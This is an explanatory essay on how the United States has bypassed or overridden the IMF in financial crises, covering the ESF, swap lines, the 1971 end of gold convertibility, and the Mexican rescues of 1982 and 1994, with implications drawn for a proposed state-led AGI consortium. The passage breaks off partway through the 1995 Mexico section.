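# How dominant states have bypassed multilateral institutions in financial crises, and what this implies for an AGI consortium

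## How the IMF decides, and how a state can lend without it

The International Monetary Fund (IMF) lends to countries that can no longer pay their bills abroad. It has 191 members, and its rules set who may borrow, how much, and who votes on the loan. Since the 1960s the United States, its largest shareholder, has several times departed from this process during a financial crisis, either by lending dollars from its own Treasury or its central bank, the Federal Reserve, or by getting the IMF to lend after less deliberation than usual. The best-known cases are the rescue of Mexico in 1995 and the Federal Reserve's dollar loans to other central banks in 2008.

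These cases bear on a proposal for several governments to form a consortium that would fund and oversee the development of artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI able to do essentially all the economically useful work that people do. One member would probably hold most of the computing power and most of the votes. In an emergency, it would have to choose whether to work through the consortium, put pressure on it, or act without it, a choice the United States has often faced in financial crises. How far the comparison holds depends on the details of the financial cases, which are hard to follow without knowing how the IMF lends and what the United States can do on its own.

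### Why a country runs out of dollars

A government can get its own currency at home, but if it owes dollars, it has to earn them from exports, borrow them, or take them from its central bank's reserves, the stock of foreign currency held for such purposes. The central bank can create its own currency at will but not dollars, so it can supply dollars to its banks only up to the size of its reserves, as the think tank Brookings explains in *What are Federal Reserve swap lines?*

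Argentina in the autumn of 2025 shows how quickly a country can run down that stock. More than half of its debt is in foreign currencies. According to the Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Financial Support to Argentina* (2025), investors grew nervous before the elections of 26 October and sold pesos. The central bank had promised to keep the peso within an exchange-rate band, so it bought pesos with dollars. In three days it sold more than $1.1 billion of its roughly $40 billion in foreign currency holdings. At that pace the holdings would have lasted about three and a half months, and in practice much less, because the bank's foreign-currency debts largely offset its assets.

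This pressure reinforces itself. Every dollar the central bank sells makes it more likely that the bank will let the peso fall, which gives anyone still holding pesos a reason to sell first. If the peso does fall, imports cost more and the dollar debt grows when measured in pesos. A country that could have paid its debts over ten years may fail to pay them this month. To a lender, it looks much like a country that could never have paid, and the lender has to decide which it is before the reserves run out.

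Crises can spread because banks everywhere borrow and lend in dollars. When lenders refuse to renew a foreign bank's short-term dollar loans, the bank sells dollar assets to raise cash. If many banks do this at once, asset prices fall and dollar interest rates rise for everybody, including Americans. According to Brookings, foreign investors sold about $150 billion of US Treasury securities in March 2020, at the start of the Covid pandemic, and another $70 billion in April. Investors who have lost money in one country also tend to pull out of similar countries. The danger of contagion is the usual public reason for a rescue, but it is a stronger reason in some cases than in others, because many crises do not spread. Argentina's earlier crises generally did not spill over to the United States or the wider world, according to the Congressional Research Service.

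### How the IMF makes a loan

A lender of last resort is an institution that lends in a panic, when nobody else will. The Federal Reserve does this for American banks, and the IMF is the main institution that does it for countries.

A loan begins with a request from the country. According to the factsheet *IMF Lending*, a staff team then discusses with the government how much money it needs and which policies would reduce that need. The government sets out the agreed programme in a "Letter of Intent" to the IMF's Executive Board, and once the Board approves, the IMF pays out the money in instalments, or tranches, according to a description published by the Irish parliament (Oireachtas 2008). Before each tranche, the IMF checks that the borrower has made the policy changes it promised. These requirements are called conditionality, and the IMF can waive them. Argentina missed the reserve target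 in its 2025 programme, asked for a waiver in August, and got one.

Members control lending through the Executive Board. Formally, all powers belong to the Board of Governors, usually finance ministers or central bank heads, but it normally meets once a year and has delegated most decisions to the Executive Board. The Executive Board has 25 directors, elected by single countries or groups, and meets several times a week, chaired by the managing director. According to the IMF, it works largely from papers that management and staff prepare. Only the managing director can propose a loan. By the time a director from a small country sees the proposal, others have settled the amount and conditions, and the director can accept, object or abstain.

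A member's votes in the IMF depend mostly on its quota, its financial stake in the Fund, which broadly reflects its weight in the world economy. The IMF counts quotas in special drawing rights (SDRs), a reserve asset it created, worth about $1.36 each in April 2025. Each member gets one vote for every 100,000 SDRs of quota, plus an equal share of the basic votes, which make up 5.502 per cent of all votes. Ethiopia's quota of 300.7 million SDRs, for example, gives it about 3,007 votes. Basic votes raise its total to 4,459, or 0.09 per cent of all votes, compared with its 0.06 per cent share of quotas (Yaregal, 2026, *IMF Gives Ethiopia and Other Members Until November to Approve 50% Quota*). The IMF lists the American quota as 82,994 million SDRs, which works out at roughly 831,000 votes including basic votes, about 186 times Ethiopia's total.

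The American share comes to 16.49 per cent, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The International Monetary Fund* (2025). What that share can do depends on the size of majority that each decision needs. A table from the IMF (2016) lists the special majorities:

| Decision | Share of votes needed | Can the United States block it alone? |
|---|---|---|
| Approving a country's loan | 50% | No |
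| Setting the IMF's interest charges; suspending a member's voting rights | 70% | No |
| Changing quotas, selling gold, allocating SDRs, expelling a member, amending the founding treaty | 85% | Yes |

The veto in the last row is simple subtraction. If the United States holds out, everyone else together has 83.51 per cent, which is short of 85. (Amendments and expulsions need a majority of the member countries as well.)

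A veto of this kind has delayed a 50 per cent increase in IMF quotas, which the Board of Governors approved in December 2023. By 29 October 2025, 132 members had consented, according to the IMF's *Extension of the Period for Consent Under the 16th GRQ*. The US Congress had not passed the law that American consent requires, and the Congressional Research Service notes that the increase cannot take effect without the United States. In April 2026 the managing director, Kristalina Georgieva, still hoped for approval within the year, Lawder and Shalal reported for Reuters. The Executive Board moved the deadline for consent to May 2026 and later to 15 November.

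The United States has no such veto over loans. It has a sixth of the votes, so it needs allies to pass a programme or to stop one. But its share of the votes understates its power. Political scientists measure voting power by how often a member's switch from yes to no would change the result, across all the ways the others might vote. A large shareholder facing many small ones can change the result more often than its share suggests. *Optimising the decision threshold in a weighted voting system* (2025) cites 2002 work by Dennis Leech that found American power at the IMF to be much greater than its share of the votes. Such measures assume that directors vote independently and that votes decide the outcome, and both assumptions are doubtful at the IMF.

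Quotas also govern borrowing. A member can normally borrow up to 200 per cent of its quota in a year and 600 per cent in total. *Lending*, a chapter of the IMF's 2025 annual report, records that the Board confirmed both limits in December 2024. For Ethiopia they are about 601 million SDRs a year and 1.8 billion in total, or roughly $820 million and $2.4 billion. Loans above the limits, called exceptional access, are allowed. The Board's summing-up describes the limits as "not ceilings but thresholds for enhanced scrutiny and safeguards". A big loan therefore needs a stronger case, and somebody has to judge, often within days, whether the case is strong enough. That judgement is an obvious one for a powerful member to try to influence.

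### The Exchange Stabilization Fund

The United States has two ways to lend to a foreign country in crisis without an IMF vote or a new vote in Congress. The Treasury controls the older one.

The US Treasury can lend without the IMF by using its Exchange Stabilization Fund (ESF). Congress created the fund in the Gold Reserve Act of 30 January 1934 to steady the dollar's exchange rate, at a time when countries were devaluing their currencies against one another. The United States had just devalued too, and $2 billion of the proceeds became the fund's capital. In 1945, $1.8 billion of that capital went towards the American subscription to the new IMF, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Treasury's Exchange Stabilization Fund* (2026).

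In 1976, after the system of fixed exchange rates had ended, Congress replaced the Exchange Stabilization Fund's mandate to stabilise the dollar with a looser requirement that its use be consistent with US obligations in the IMF on orderly exchange arrangements and a stable system of exchange rates. Within that limit, the Treasury Secretary, with the President's approval, may deal in gold, foreign exchange and "other instruments of credit and securities". The Congressional Research Service describes this authority as almost unlimited, although critics disputed in 1995 whether it covered the rescue of Mexico. The fund keeps its own earnings and does not depend on yearly appropriations. Congress mostly learns of the fund's operations afterwards, from monthly and annual reports.

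Congress added the only time limit in 1977. A loan or credit to a foreign government may not run for more than six months in any twelve-month period unless the President tells Congress in writing that unique or emergency circumstances require it. Congress does not have to agree, so a president who gives this notice can make the longer loan. Presidents gave notice for Mexico in 1982 and 1995 and for Brazil in 1998.

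Money is the tighter constraint. The Treasury Department's *Exchange Stabilization Fund Balance Sheet* (2026) shows total assets of $218.7 billion on 31 July 2026, but that total overstates the fund's resources. About $173 billion of it is SDRs, which are offset by SDR-related liabilities of almost exactly the same amount. The fund's net position was $44.1 billion. It held a similar amount in liquid assets, with $25.0 billion in US Treasury securities and about $19 billion in euro and yen assets. The Treasury has open agreements to lend up to $9 billion to Mexico and up to $20 billion to Argentina, with nothing drawn on either. If both countries drew the full amount, the $29 billion total would exceed the fund's holdings of Treasury securities.

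The Secretary can raise more dollars for the ESF in two ways, both of which need the Federal Reserve's cooperation. The ESF can temporarily sell SDRs to the Federal Reserve for dollars. It can also sell the Federal Reserve foreign currency and promise to buy it back later, which is known as warehousing. The Federal Reserve currently caps warehousing at $5 billion, but it raised the cap to $20 billion in 1995. For comparison, Lawder and Shalal put the IMF's lending capacity at $1 trillion. The ESF can act quickly and quietly, and it can finance one large rescue or a few small ones.

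### How a swap line works

The second tool is the swap line, an agreement under which one central bank or treasury lends its currency in exchange for another and reverses the exchange later at the same rate. The Federal Open Market Committee (FOMC), which sets American interest rates, decides on the Federal Reserve's swap lines. The Treasury can also make swaps through the ESF, as in its agreement with Argentina.

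Suppose that the Federal Reserve lends $10 billion to a foreign central bank for 84 days at 5 per cent a year, and that a dollar costs 20 pesos on the first day. Two exchanges take place:

| Day | The Federal Reserve hands over | The foreign central bank hands over |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | $10 billion | 200 billion pesos |
| 84 | 200 billion pesos | $10 billion, plus interest |

Money markets count a year as 360 days, so the interest is

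$10 billion × 0.05 × 84/360 ≈ $117 million.

Real swaps work the same way. In Brookings' example, the European Central Bank drew $36.3 billion for seven days at 0.45 per cent on 18 March 2020. By the same formula, the interest came to about $3.2 million.

If the peso falls from 20 to the dollar to 25 during those 84 days, the Federal Reserve's 200 billion pesos are worth only $8 billion on the market. The Federal Reserve loses nothing as long as it is repaid, because the contract fixed the rate for the return exchange on day 0. The foreign central bank still owes $10 billion plus interest, and the pesos go back at the old rate. The Federal Reserve loses only if the foreign central bank fails to pay, since it would then hold pesos worth $8 billion against that larger claim. The pesos are poor collateral because they would lose value in the same event that made default likely. The lender's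 real protection is the other central bank's willingness and ability to find dollars, which is one good reason to choose borrowers carefully.

The borrower carries the rest of the risk, and the amount depends on what it does with the dollars. If it lends them to its own commercial banks, it bears the loss if one of them fails, because the Federal Reserve has no dealings with those banks. If it sells the dollars to prop up its currency, it takes a much bigger risk. It would collect 200 billion pesos for the $10 billion, and if the peso then fell to 25 to the dollar, it would have to spend about 253 billion pesos to buy back what it owes. A swap line suits a country whose banks are short of dollars for a few weeks. It can also give a country more time to defend an exchange rate that investors no longer believe in, but the country risks a loss like this one.

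The Federal Reserve creates the dollars it lends, so unlike the ESF it cannot run out of them. It is also legally independent of the President. The decision for the United States to lend outside the IMF may therefore belong to the Treasury Secretary, acting with the President's approval, or to a committee of central bankers whom the President cannot instruct, and the two will not always agree.

### Bypass and override

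A dominant state *bypasses* a multilateral body when it responds to a crisis with its own tools instead of working through the body responsible for the problem. It *overrides* the body when it gets that body to act but sets aside its normal rules or deliberation.

The US bypassed the IMF when it supported Argentina in October 2025. The IMF had agreed a $20 billion programme with the country that April, and the US Treasury added a $20 billion swap line from its Exchange Stabilization Fund (ESF). The IMF's Executive Board had no vote on the swap line, and neither government had published the terms by the end of December.

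The IMF's own loan to Mexico in early 1995 is an example of an override. At American urging, the IMF lent far more than its normal limit, and its directors had little time to examine the case. The political scientist Randall Stone described the general pattern in a talk summarized by PONARS Eurasia, an academic network. Formally, the managing director makes a proposal and the directors then consider it. When the United States cares enough, its officials intervene before the proposal is made, and by the time the Board meets, most of the states that object will abstain rather than vote against it.

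Whether a state overrides the IMF or bypasses it determines whose money is at risk. An override commits the whole membership's resources on one member's judgement, and the other members share responsibility for a decision they barely discussed. They are at least present when it is made, and the loan still comes with IMF conditions and monitoring. In a bypass, the other members have no say, but their money is not at risk. The ESF alone, for example, would have borne a loss on the Argentine swap. One rescue can involve both, as Mexico's did. American delay over the quota increase is neither, because the United States is using a vote that the rules plainly give it.

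### Stone's argument: why the others put up with it

Stone's *Controlling Institutions* (2011) offers an explanation of why a powerful member would bother with rules if it can push them aside when it likes, and the greater puzzle of why the other members stay. The book uses the IMF as its main case, and *Informal governance in international organizations* (Stone 2013) gives a shorter version of the argument. Informal governance means unwritten practices that give powerful members more control over an institution than its formal rules do.

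Stone argues that formal rules largely determine what an international organisation does in ordinary times, when most of its work is routine and no great power cares much about any single decision. In his view, these rules give small members more control than their economic or military weight would. At the IMF, small members have basic votes, seats on the Board, and a standard procedure that applies to everyone.

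In a crisis, a small country can still credibly promise to follow the rules, because breaking them would leave it worse off. The leading state can't do so when its interests are intense, because it has an *outside option*, something it can achieve without the institution. Everyone expects it to use that option if the rules would seriously hurt its interests. The ESF and the Federal Reserve's swap lines are outside options. Stone adds that the option must also threaten to leave other states worse off. Those states can see what would happen if they refused, so the option works without being used, and in Stone's view the skill lies in never having to carry out the threat.

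The leading state gets temporary control of the IMF when it cares most, and in return the other members get a larger share of control in normal periods. This bargain is unwritten, but the IMF's design reflects it. Stone describes the Executive Board as weak and the management as strong, and regards this as a back channel for American control, because a state that can reach the managing director early does not need to win an argument among 25 directors. The World Trade Organization handles disputes through panels that must justify their rulings in legal terms, which leaves much less room for private pressure. Stone expects more informality where one state dominates and its interests vary sharply from case to case, and more law where several states are strong enough to manipulate the agenda.

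What keeps the leading state from taking control every week is that the others can leave, or stop caring about the institution. Some invented numbers make the limit visible. Say a small member gains 10 in a year when the rules hold, loses 30 in a year when the leader takes over, and would get 0 by leaving. If *p* is the share of years with an override, the member stays as long as

10(1 − *p*) − 30*p* ≥ 0,

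which means that *p* can be at most one in four. Now suppose that a regional lending fund opens and leaving becomes worth 4. The most the member will tolerate falls to 15 per cent. Stone's own model is a fuller game between states, but it has the same constraint at its centre, and this is the hard meaning Stone gives to the soft word "legitimacy": membership, overrides included, has to be worth more than exit. Too much interference uses that margin up. Too little room for it, and the leading state walks away, which also makes membership worth less to everybody else. Stone cites the UN Security Council as a body the United States pushed aside when it would not support American policy in Yugoslavia and Iraq, and the IMF as one that leaned so far towards American preferences that it lost much of its standing in the developing world.

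Stone also writes that constitutional barriers generally keep the United States from responding to foreign crises with the speed or the resources of the IMF. Congress restricted the ESF after Mexico, and the big loans of 2008 came from a central bank that the President does not control. These limits weaken the American outside option, but it can still give leverage without being as good as the IMF. Its strength has gone up and down over the decades, and if Stone is right, American influence inside the IMF should have gone up and down with it. If structural power works best unused, then a state that bypasses the institution and lends on its own has probably found it too slow, too small or too unwilling, and found that threatening to lend alone did not fix the problem.

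### What would count against the argument

Stone makes testable predictions. American influence should show up when the United States pushes for exceptions to the rules, those exceptions should go only to countries that matter to it, and they should come when the borrower urgently needs money. If unimportant countries got exceptions just as often, or if American pressure were as visible in routine loans as in emergencies, the idea of a bargain between ordinary and extraordinary times would be in doubt. Stone tests this statistically on the IMF's records of which conditions it imposed, changed and waived. The book's five crises, from Mexico in 1994–95 to Argentina in 2001, illustrate the mechanism, as does a separate study of six crises that Stone wrote for the IMF. The book's five could not do much more than that, because all were major crises and the test also requires cases in which Washington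 cared little.

Mareike Kleine's research on the European Union, which Stone summarises, also challenges the argument, because it suggests that deference within an institution need not follow power. Governments there regularly depart from the formal voting rules to protect one another from trouble at home, and Kleine saw no sign that richer or larger states got more of this protection. The country holding the rotating presidency judges whether a government asking for special treatment really needs it. Stone replies that these were routine laws with low stakes, and that the euro-area bailouts, where German interests were critical, looked very different. That may well be right, but the stakes have to be measured independently. If a case is classed as low-stakes after the event because power did not matter in it, no case could count against the argument.

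A third possibility is that IMF staff strongly influence lending decisions. Jeffrey Chwieroth found that countries whose top economic officials had trained in Anglo-American economics departments received substantially larger IMF loans, presumably because IMF economists trust people who think as they do. He also found that countries close to the United States received larger loans. Both effects seem to be real, but we cannot tell from his design whether they operate in the same countries. In a single rescue, a generous loan to an American ally is therefore weak evidence of American pressure if the ally's finance minister has, for example, a doctorate from the University of Chicago.

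The claim that overriding the IMF too often harms the United States is the hardest to test. If the United States did so repeatedly and other members kept paying in, borrowing and following the IMF's advice as before, overuse would do it no harm, and the main restraint in Stone's account would disappear. Evidence of harm would include members building rival funds, accumulating reserves to avoid ever needing the IMF, or demanding tighter rules. But each of these can have other causes. For example, a country that has just been through a currency crisis has good reason to save dollars, whatever it thinks of the United States.

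Finally, a rival explanation is that members let a few officials decide because crises demand speed and secrecy, which a boardroom of around 100 people cannot offer. On this view everyone gains from a fast decision, including small countries, so no bargain between strong and weak is needed. Felicity Vabulas and Duncan Snidal similarly argue that states choose organisations without a treaty or secretariat when they value quick, confidential decisions. The explanations based on speed and on power both predict much of what happens in a rescue, including a hurried meeting and a deal made beforehand, but they differ on who gets helped. If speed were the only reason, a small country in sudden trouble would get the same quick treatment whether or not it mattered to the United States.

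## 1961–1994: Swaps, the end of gold convertibility and bridge loans

The United States built its first credit network outside the IMF to protect itself. Under the Bretton Woods system, set up at the 1944 conference that created the IMF, other countries fixed their currencies to the dollar, and the United States promised to sell gold to foreign central banks at $35 an ounce. Around 1960, foreigners' dollar claims outgrew the American gold stock. Any central bank that doubted the dollar could ask for gold, and each request gave the others a reason to ask before the gold ran out.

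### The first swap network

The Treasury began trading foreign currencies through the ESF in March 1961, but the fund was small because most of its capital had gone to the IMF. Treasury officials wanted the Federal Reserve to join in. Some members of the FOMC doubted that the law allowed it, but the Federal Reserve's general counsel concluded that it did, and the committee authorised the first swap lines in February 1962. The Bank of France signed the first agreement, for $50 million, in March.

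The swap lines took away a central bank's reason to ask for gold. Suppose the Bank of France holds $50 million more than it wants and fears that the dollar will fall. The Federal Reserve swaps $50 million for francs, and both sides promise to reverse the exchange in three months at the same rate. The Federal Reserve then uses the francs to buy the unwanted $50 million. The Bank of France ends up with as many dollars as before, but the Federal Reserve has promised to take back $50 million of them at today's rate and so bears the loss if the dollar falls.

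This was only a temporary solution. If dollars flowed back to the United States within a few months, the Federal Reserve could buy francs cheaply and close the swap. Otherwise, the United States had to get the francs another way, such as by selling gold or borrowing from the IMF.

The IMF could not have replaced the swaps in 1962. The American quota was about $4.1 billion, and the IMF held less than half that amount in the continental European currencies that the United States would have needed. Ten rich countries agreed to lend the IMF up to $6 billion more from October 1962, but they kept the right to decide each time whether to lend. An American request would also have gone to the Executive Board, and every member would have learned that the dollar was in trouble. Once two central banks had signed a swap agreement, a swap took only a telephone call and came without conditions.

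Other countries soon used the lines too. In November 1964, when investors were selling sterling, central banks and the US Export-Import Bank put together $3 billion for Britain in about a day. The following May, Britain borrowed $1.4 billion from the IMF and used much of it to repay them. Most later rescues followed the same pattern, with central banks providing money quickly and the IMF making the longer loan.

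The network also supplied dollars indirectly to private banks. By the 1960s, banks in Europe were taking deposits and making loans in dollars, in the eurodollar market. Dollars became scarce in this market after Britain devalued the pound in November 1967. The Bank for International Settlements (BIS), a bank in Switzerland that serves central banks, drew $346 million from the Federal Reserve, and West Germany's central bank drew $300 million, to lend to European banks. Schenk and McCauley, in *Central bank swaps then and now*, use such operations to dispute the common view that swaps once served only to manage exchange rates. More than forty years before 2008, the Federal Reserve was already using foreign central banks to steady a dollar market outside the United States.

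The swap lines grew from $900 million at the end of 1962 to $11.2 billion by August 1971. Mexico, which joined in 1967, was the only developing country among the partners. A government outside the network had to go to the IMF or ask Washington for a special arrangement.

### August 1971: the end of gold convertibility

By the summer of 1971 the United States had about $10 billion of gold, and foreign governments and central banks held more than three times that amount in dollars. In the second week of August Britain asked the United States to protect part of its dollar holdings against a devaluation. According to most later accounts, Britain wanted a swap of the usual kind, but some American officials understood the request as a demand for $3 billion in gold.

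President Nixon took about fifteen advisers to Camp David on Friday 13 August. Treasury Secretary John Connally wanted to stop selling gold. Arthur Burns, the chairman of the Federal Reserve, argued against it and lost. Neither the Secretary of State nor the national security adviser attended, and Nixon consulted no foreign government. On Sunday evening he announced on television that the United States would stop converting dollars into gold and put a 10 per cent surcharge on imports.

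The IMF's managing director, Pierre-Paul Schweitzer, heard the news at the Treasury shortly before the broadcast. Connally informed the IMF by letter the same day that the United States no longer freely bought and sold gold. After the decision had taken effect, Paul Volcker, then a senior Treasury official, flew to London to explain it to European officials.

The IMF's founding treaty obliged each member to keep its currency within 1 per cent of a declared value. The United States had met this obligation by standing ready to trade gold, but after 15 August it no longer traded gold or did anything else to hold the dollar's rate. The treaty's penalties for a breach were better suited to countries that needed to borrow from the IMF. The IMF could stop lending to the offender, which would hardly have hurt the United States, and could eventually expel it, which would have deprived the IMF of its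 largest shareholder.

There was a reasonable argument for secrecy, but only in the days before the announcement. If Nixon had asked more than a hundred IMF members whether he could stop selling gold, their central banks would have asked for gold at once. The need for secrecy doesn't explain the import surcharge, which gave the United States a concession to offer in the negotiations that followed. Schweitzer angered the Treasury by suggesting publicly that the United States should devalue the dollar as its contribution to a settlement. The United States later opposed another term for him, and he left in 1973.

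The other members approved the change in stages, each time after the fact:

| Date | What happened |
|---|---|
| December 1971 | Ten rich countries agree on new exchange rates at the Smithsonian Institution in Washington. The dollar falls to $38 an ounce of gold, the United States drops the surcharge, and the IMF's Executive Board temporarily lets currencies move by 2.25 per cent |
| March 1973 | The new rates collapse, and the main currencies float |
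| January 1976 | Ministers meeting in Jamaica agree to amend the treaty so that each country can choose its own exchange-rate system |
| April 1978 | The amendment takes effect |

The IMF's practice therefore differed from its treaty for more than six and a half years. The amended treaty allows a return to a general system of fixed rates only by an 85 per cent majority, so the United States, which had broken the original fixed-rate rule, can veto its return by itself.

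Other governments had little choice, because refusing to hold dollars would have pushed up their currencies and hurt their exporters. Many also came to prefer floating rates once money was moving too fast for central banks to resist, so their consent in 1976 is not good evidence that the United States forced the outcome on them. But they never got a vote before the decision. When the gold sales stopped, the Federal Reserve still owed its swap partners about $3 billion in foreign currencies. It took most of the decade to repay all of it, at a loss.

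### Britain in 1976: a loan with a deadline

The United States bypassed the IMF itself but did not necessarily want other countries to do so. In the spring of 1976 Britain had high inflation, heavy government borrowing and a falling pound. On 7 June it announced a $5.3 billion credit from the central banks of the main industrial countries and the BIS. The United States supplied $2 billion, half from the Federal Reserve and half from the ESF.

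The credit ran for three months and Britain could renew it once, so it had to repay by early December. American officials, above all Treasury Secretary William Simon and his deputy Edwin Yeo, insisted on this limit and on a promise that Britain would go to the IMF if it could not repay. They thought that the British government had to cut its spending, and that the IMF was better placed than the United States to demand this.

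Britain drew about $1.5 billion. The pound kept falling, and on 29 September the government announced that it would ask the IMF for $3.9 billion, which would be the largest loan the Fund had made. The prime minister, James Callaghan, still tried to avoid the IMF's conditions. He appealed to President Ford and to the West German chancellor, Helmut Schmidt. In November he sent a minister to Washington to ask for separate help with sterling, but the Americans wanted an IMF agreement first.

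In December the cabinet accepted spending cuts of £1 billion for the next financial year and £1.5 billion for the year after. Britain repaid the June credit on time, and the IMF's Executive Board approved the new loan on 3 January 1977. The central banks agreed to the extra support Callaghan wanted only after that approval.

The deadline on the June credit meant the government could not wait until spring for the economy to improve, although the credit did not create Britain's problem and the fall in the pound might have driven the government to the IMF anyway. The episode also reverses Stone's argument about outside options. The United States gained influence by refusing to let its own money replace the IMF's, and it had the IMF, with more than a hundred members, make the unpopular demands.

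### Mexico in August 1982

Mexico borrowed heavily against its oil in the late 1970s, mostly from commercial banks. Oil prices then fell and interest rates reached record highs. The Federal Reserve helped Mexico through the spring with overnight swaps, which made Mexico's published reserves look healthier at the end of the month. In early August Mexico drew its entire $700 million swap line, but that money soon ran out. When the finance minister, Jesús Silva Herzog, arrived in Washington on Friday 13 August, Mexico had less than $200 million in usable reserves.

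Silva Herzog met the IMF's managing director, Jacques de Larosière, as well as Treasury officials and Volcker, who now chaired the Federal Reserve. De Larosière was willing to help, but the IMF could not lend before agreeing a programme, and Mexico needed dollars within days. American officials spent the weekend looking for money the government could commit without a new law.

They found much of it outside the usual tools of finance. The government agreed to pay $1 billion in advance for Mexican oil, which it would store in its emergency reserve, and to guarantee $1 billion of credit for purchases of American food. Because the oil payment would take several days to arrange, the ESF opened a $1 billion credit line to cover the gap. Other central banks joined a loan through the BIS later in the month. The whole package came to $4.55 billion, of which the United States supplied $3.625 billion,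 according to Lustig (1997), in *Mexico in Crisis, the U.S. to the Rescue*. It breaks down as follows:

| Source | Total ($ million) | American share ($ million) |
|---|---|---|
| Federal Reserve swap line, drawn in early August | 700 | 700 |
| Advance payment for oil | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Guarantees for food purchases | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Central bank loan through the BIS | 1,850 | 925 |
| Total | 4,550 | 3,625 |

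The American share of the BIS loan came from the ESF ($600 million) and the Federal Reserve ($325 million).

The terms of the oil deal nearly ended the talks. American budget officials wanted a fee of $100 million, and the Mexican president told his negotiators to come home. The two sides settled on $50 million. The IMF publishes the interest rate on its loans, and borrowers have a representative on its board. Mexico had only one possible lender that weekend, and the fee depended on which side could more easily abandon the talks. The United States could not easily do so either, because its nine largest banks had made loans to Mexican borrowers equal to more than two-fifths of the banks' capital.

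The next Friday Silva Herzog asked commercial banks to postpone repayments. Mexico sent its letter of intent to the IMF on 10 November, but de Larosière would not put the loan to the Board until the banks promised in writing to lend another $5 billion. He wanted to stop the banks from using the IMF's money to exit their loans to Mexico. The Board approved the programme on 23 December, more than four months after the weekend in Washington. The American loans ran for up to a year.

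The bridge loan prevented a default but did not restore Mexico's credit. Lustig describes six years of repeated rescheduling, followed by a debt-reduction agreement in 1990. The Federal Reserve and the Treasury gave Mexico temporary financing three more times in that period, each time while it negotiated other arrangements.

Hoskins and Coons (1995) argue in *Mexico* that repeated loans taught Mexican governments and foreign investors to expect another rescue. They write that Mexico had four crises between 1976 and 1994, each in a presidential election year and each followed by a larger American package. Hoskins, who had run the Federal Reserve Bank of Cleveland, and Coons wanted Congress to end both ESF loans to foreign governments and the Federal Reserve's swap lines.

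The claim about size depends on which 1982 figure is used. It relies on a figure of up to $1.85 billion for American short-term financing that year, but this appears to be the entire BIS loan, half of which came from other countries. Compared with Lustig's figure of $3.625 billion, the 1988 package of up to $3.5 billion was slightly smaller, even before adjusting for inflation. The concern about incentives still applies despite this correction, at least for the banks. It is weaker for Mexico's government, since several years of stagnation would tend to discourage a government from getting into debt.

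### When the United States lends directly

Mexico in 1982 fits the political scientist McDowell's general explanation of American rescues from the 1960s to 2008 in *Brother, Can You Spare a Billion?*. McDowell asks why the United States ever lends directly when it has good reasons to leave rescues to the IMF, where it has influence, shares the risk with other members and can let somebody else take the blame. According to the Maxwell School's *McDowell book examines global lending and bailout history* (2017), his answer is that it does so when it believes the IMF would be too slow or would offer too little to protect vital American interests, chiefly the American financial system.

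McDowell combines case histories with statistics, and his chapter on which countries the United States chose to rescue covers 1983 to 1999. If he is right, the United States lends directly only when American banks have enough money at risk for Washington to care and the IMF cannot provide enough money in time. A poor country that owes little to American banks would not get a direct loan, however slowly the IMF moves.

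In separate research, he counted the days between the borrower's letter of intent and the IMF Board's approval for 275 loan requests from 1984 to 2012. He used BIS figures to compare these waits with how much each borrower owed banks from the United States, Britain, France, Germany and Japan. Countries that owed those banks more waited longer during much of the 1980s, but from the 1990s they waited less.

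The reversal makes sense given who the creditors were. In the 1980s a few hundred commercial banks held most of the debt, and the IMF could delay a loan until they agreed to contribute, as it did with Mexico. By the 1990s much of the money came from bondholders, who were too numerous to bargain with and could sell within hours, so delaying a loan made the losses worse. On this reading, the IMF moved at the speed that suited the large creditor countries in both periods.

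If the United States and its allies wanted the IMF to wait in the 1980s, they were partly responsible for its slowness, so the larger argument cannot treat that slowness as an independent reason for American loans. The bridge loans and the delay look more like two parts of one strategy, in which the United States kept the borrower funded while the IMF withheld its approval to put pressure on the banks.

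Counting from the letter of intent also leaves out the negotiations before it. For Mexico in 1982, this method would give a wait of 43 days, although 132 days had passed since Silva Herzog reached Washington. Some of that delay had nothing to do with the IMF. Mexico's president nationalised the banks on 1 September, and a new government took office in December.

Bank lending is an imperfect measure of motive, too. American banks had lent a great deal to Mexico, but Mexico also shares a long border with the United States, sold it oil and sent it migrants. With a small number of rescues, many of them in Latin America, statistics can't fully separate these reasons. The banks' exposure may also explain why Washington wanted a rescue but not why it used its own money. According to *De facto bank bailouts*, the United States also steers IMF loans towards countries where its banks are exposed. Speed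 and size then have to explain the choice between lending directly and going through the IMF, and testing that requires evidence of what officials believed about the IMF before they lent. If we inferred that they thought it too slow because they went ahead without it, the theory would be impossible to refute.

### Bridge or substitute

Direct American lending was common by the early 1990s. Hoskins and Coons count 40 ESF agreements between January 1980 and June 1994, or about one every four months. Most of the loans were small and short-term. In the Mexican crisis of 1976, for example, the ESF lent $300 million while the IMF made $963 million available. American credit to foreign borrowers in this period was usually a bridge to a larger loan from the IMF or another lender, and seldom replaced one.

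American law helps to explain this. Hoskins and Coons note that, besides the six-month limit on ESF loans, Congress required an assured source of repayment. For a country in crisis, which has few assured sources of dollars, the obvious one is a forthcoming IMF loan. A Treasury Secretary who wanted to follow the rules therefore had good reason to tie the credit to an IMF programme.

A bridge loan also puts pressure on the institution whose later loan is expected to repay it. After the United States lent Mexico money in August 1982, an IMF refusal in December would have threatened repayment to the US Treasury and to a group of central banks whose governments held a large share of the IMF's votes. The IMF's directors could still formally refuse, but they were voting on a rescue already under way. This did little harm if the borrower's case was sound, but it made it harder for the Board to say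 so if the case was doubtful.

In these decades, the United States bypassed the IMF most clearly on matters concerning the dollar itself. It used swaps in the 1960s to avoid large requests to the IMF, and in 1971 it ended the dollar's convertibility into gold, an obligation it no longer wanted to meet. It mostly kept the IMF involved when lending to foreign borrowers, although the $6 billion credit line it opened for Mexico in March 1994 had no IMF programme in place to repay it.

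## 1995: The United States rescues Mexico

The United States opened that credit line on 24 March 1994, the day after an assassin killed Luis Donaldo Colosio, the leading candidate for president of Mexico. Investors were selling pesos, and Mexico's central bank was losing dollars. The Treasury and the Federal Reserve would lend only if the IMF's managing director, Michel Camdessus, first sent them a "comfort letter" endorsing Mexico's policies. He sent it the same day, according to *Tequila Hangover*, a chapter of the IMF's official history. American officials accepted the letter in place of an IMF programme. The selling eased within weeks, and Mexico did not draw on the credit line for the rest of the year.

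### Debt tied to the dollar

Mexico's government borrowed partly through cetes, short-term bills that paid a fixed number of pesos. After the assassination, investors feared a devaluation and wanted much higher interest on cetes. The government turned instead to tesobonos, short-term bills that also paid in pesos, but in an amount worth a fixed sum in dollars.

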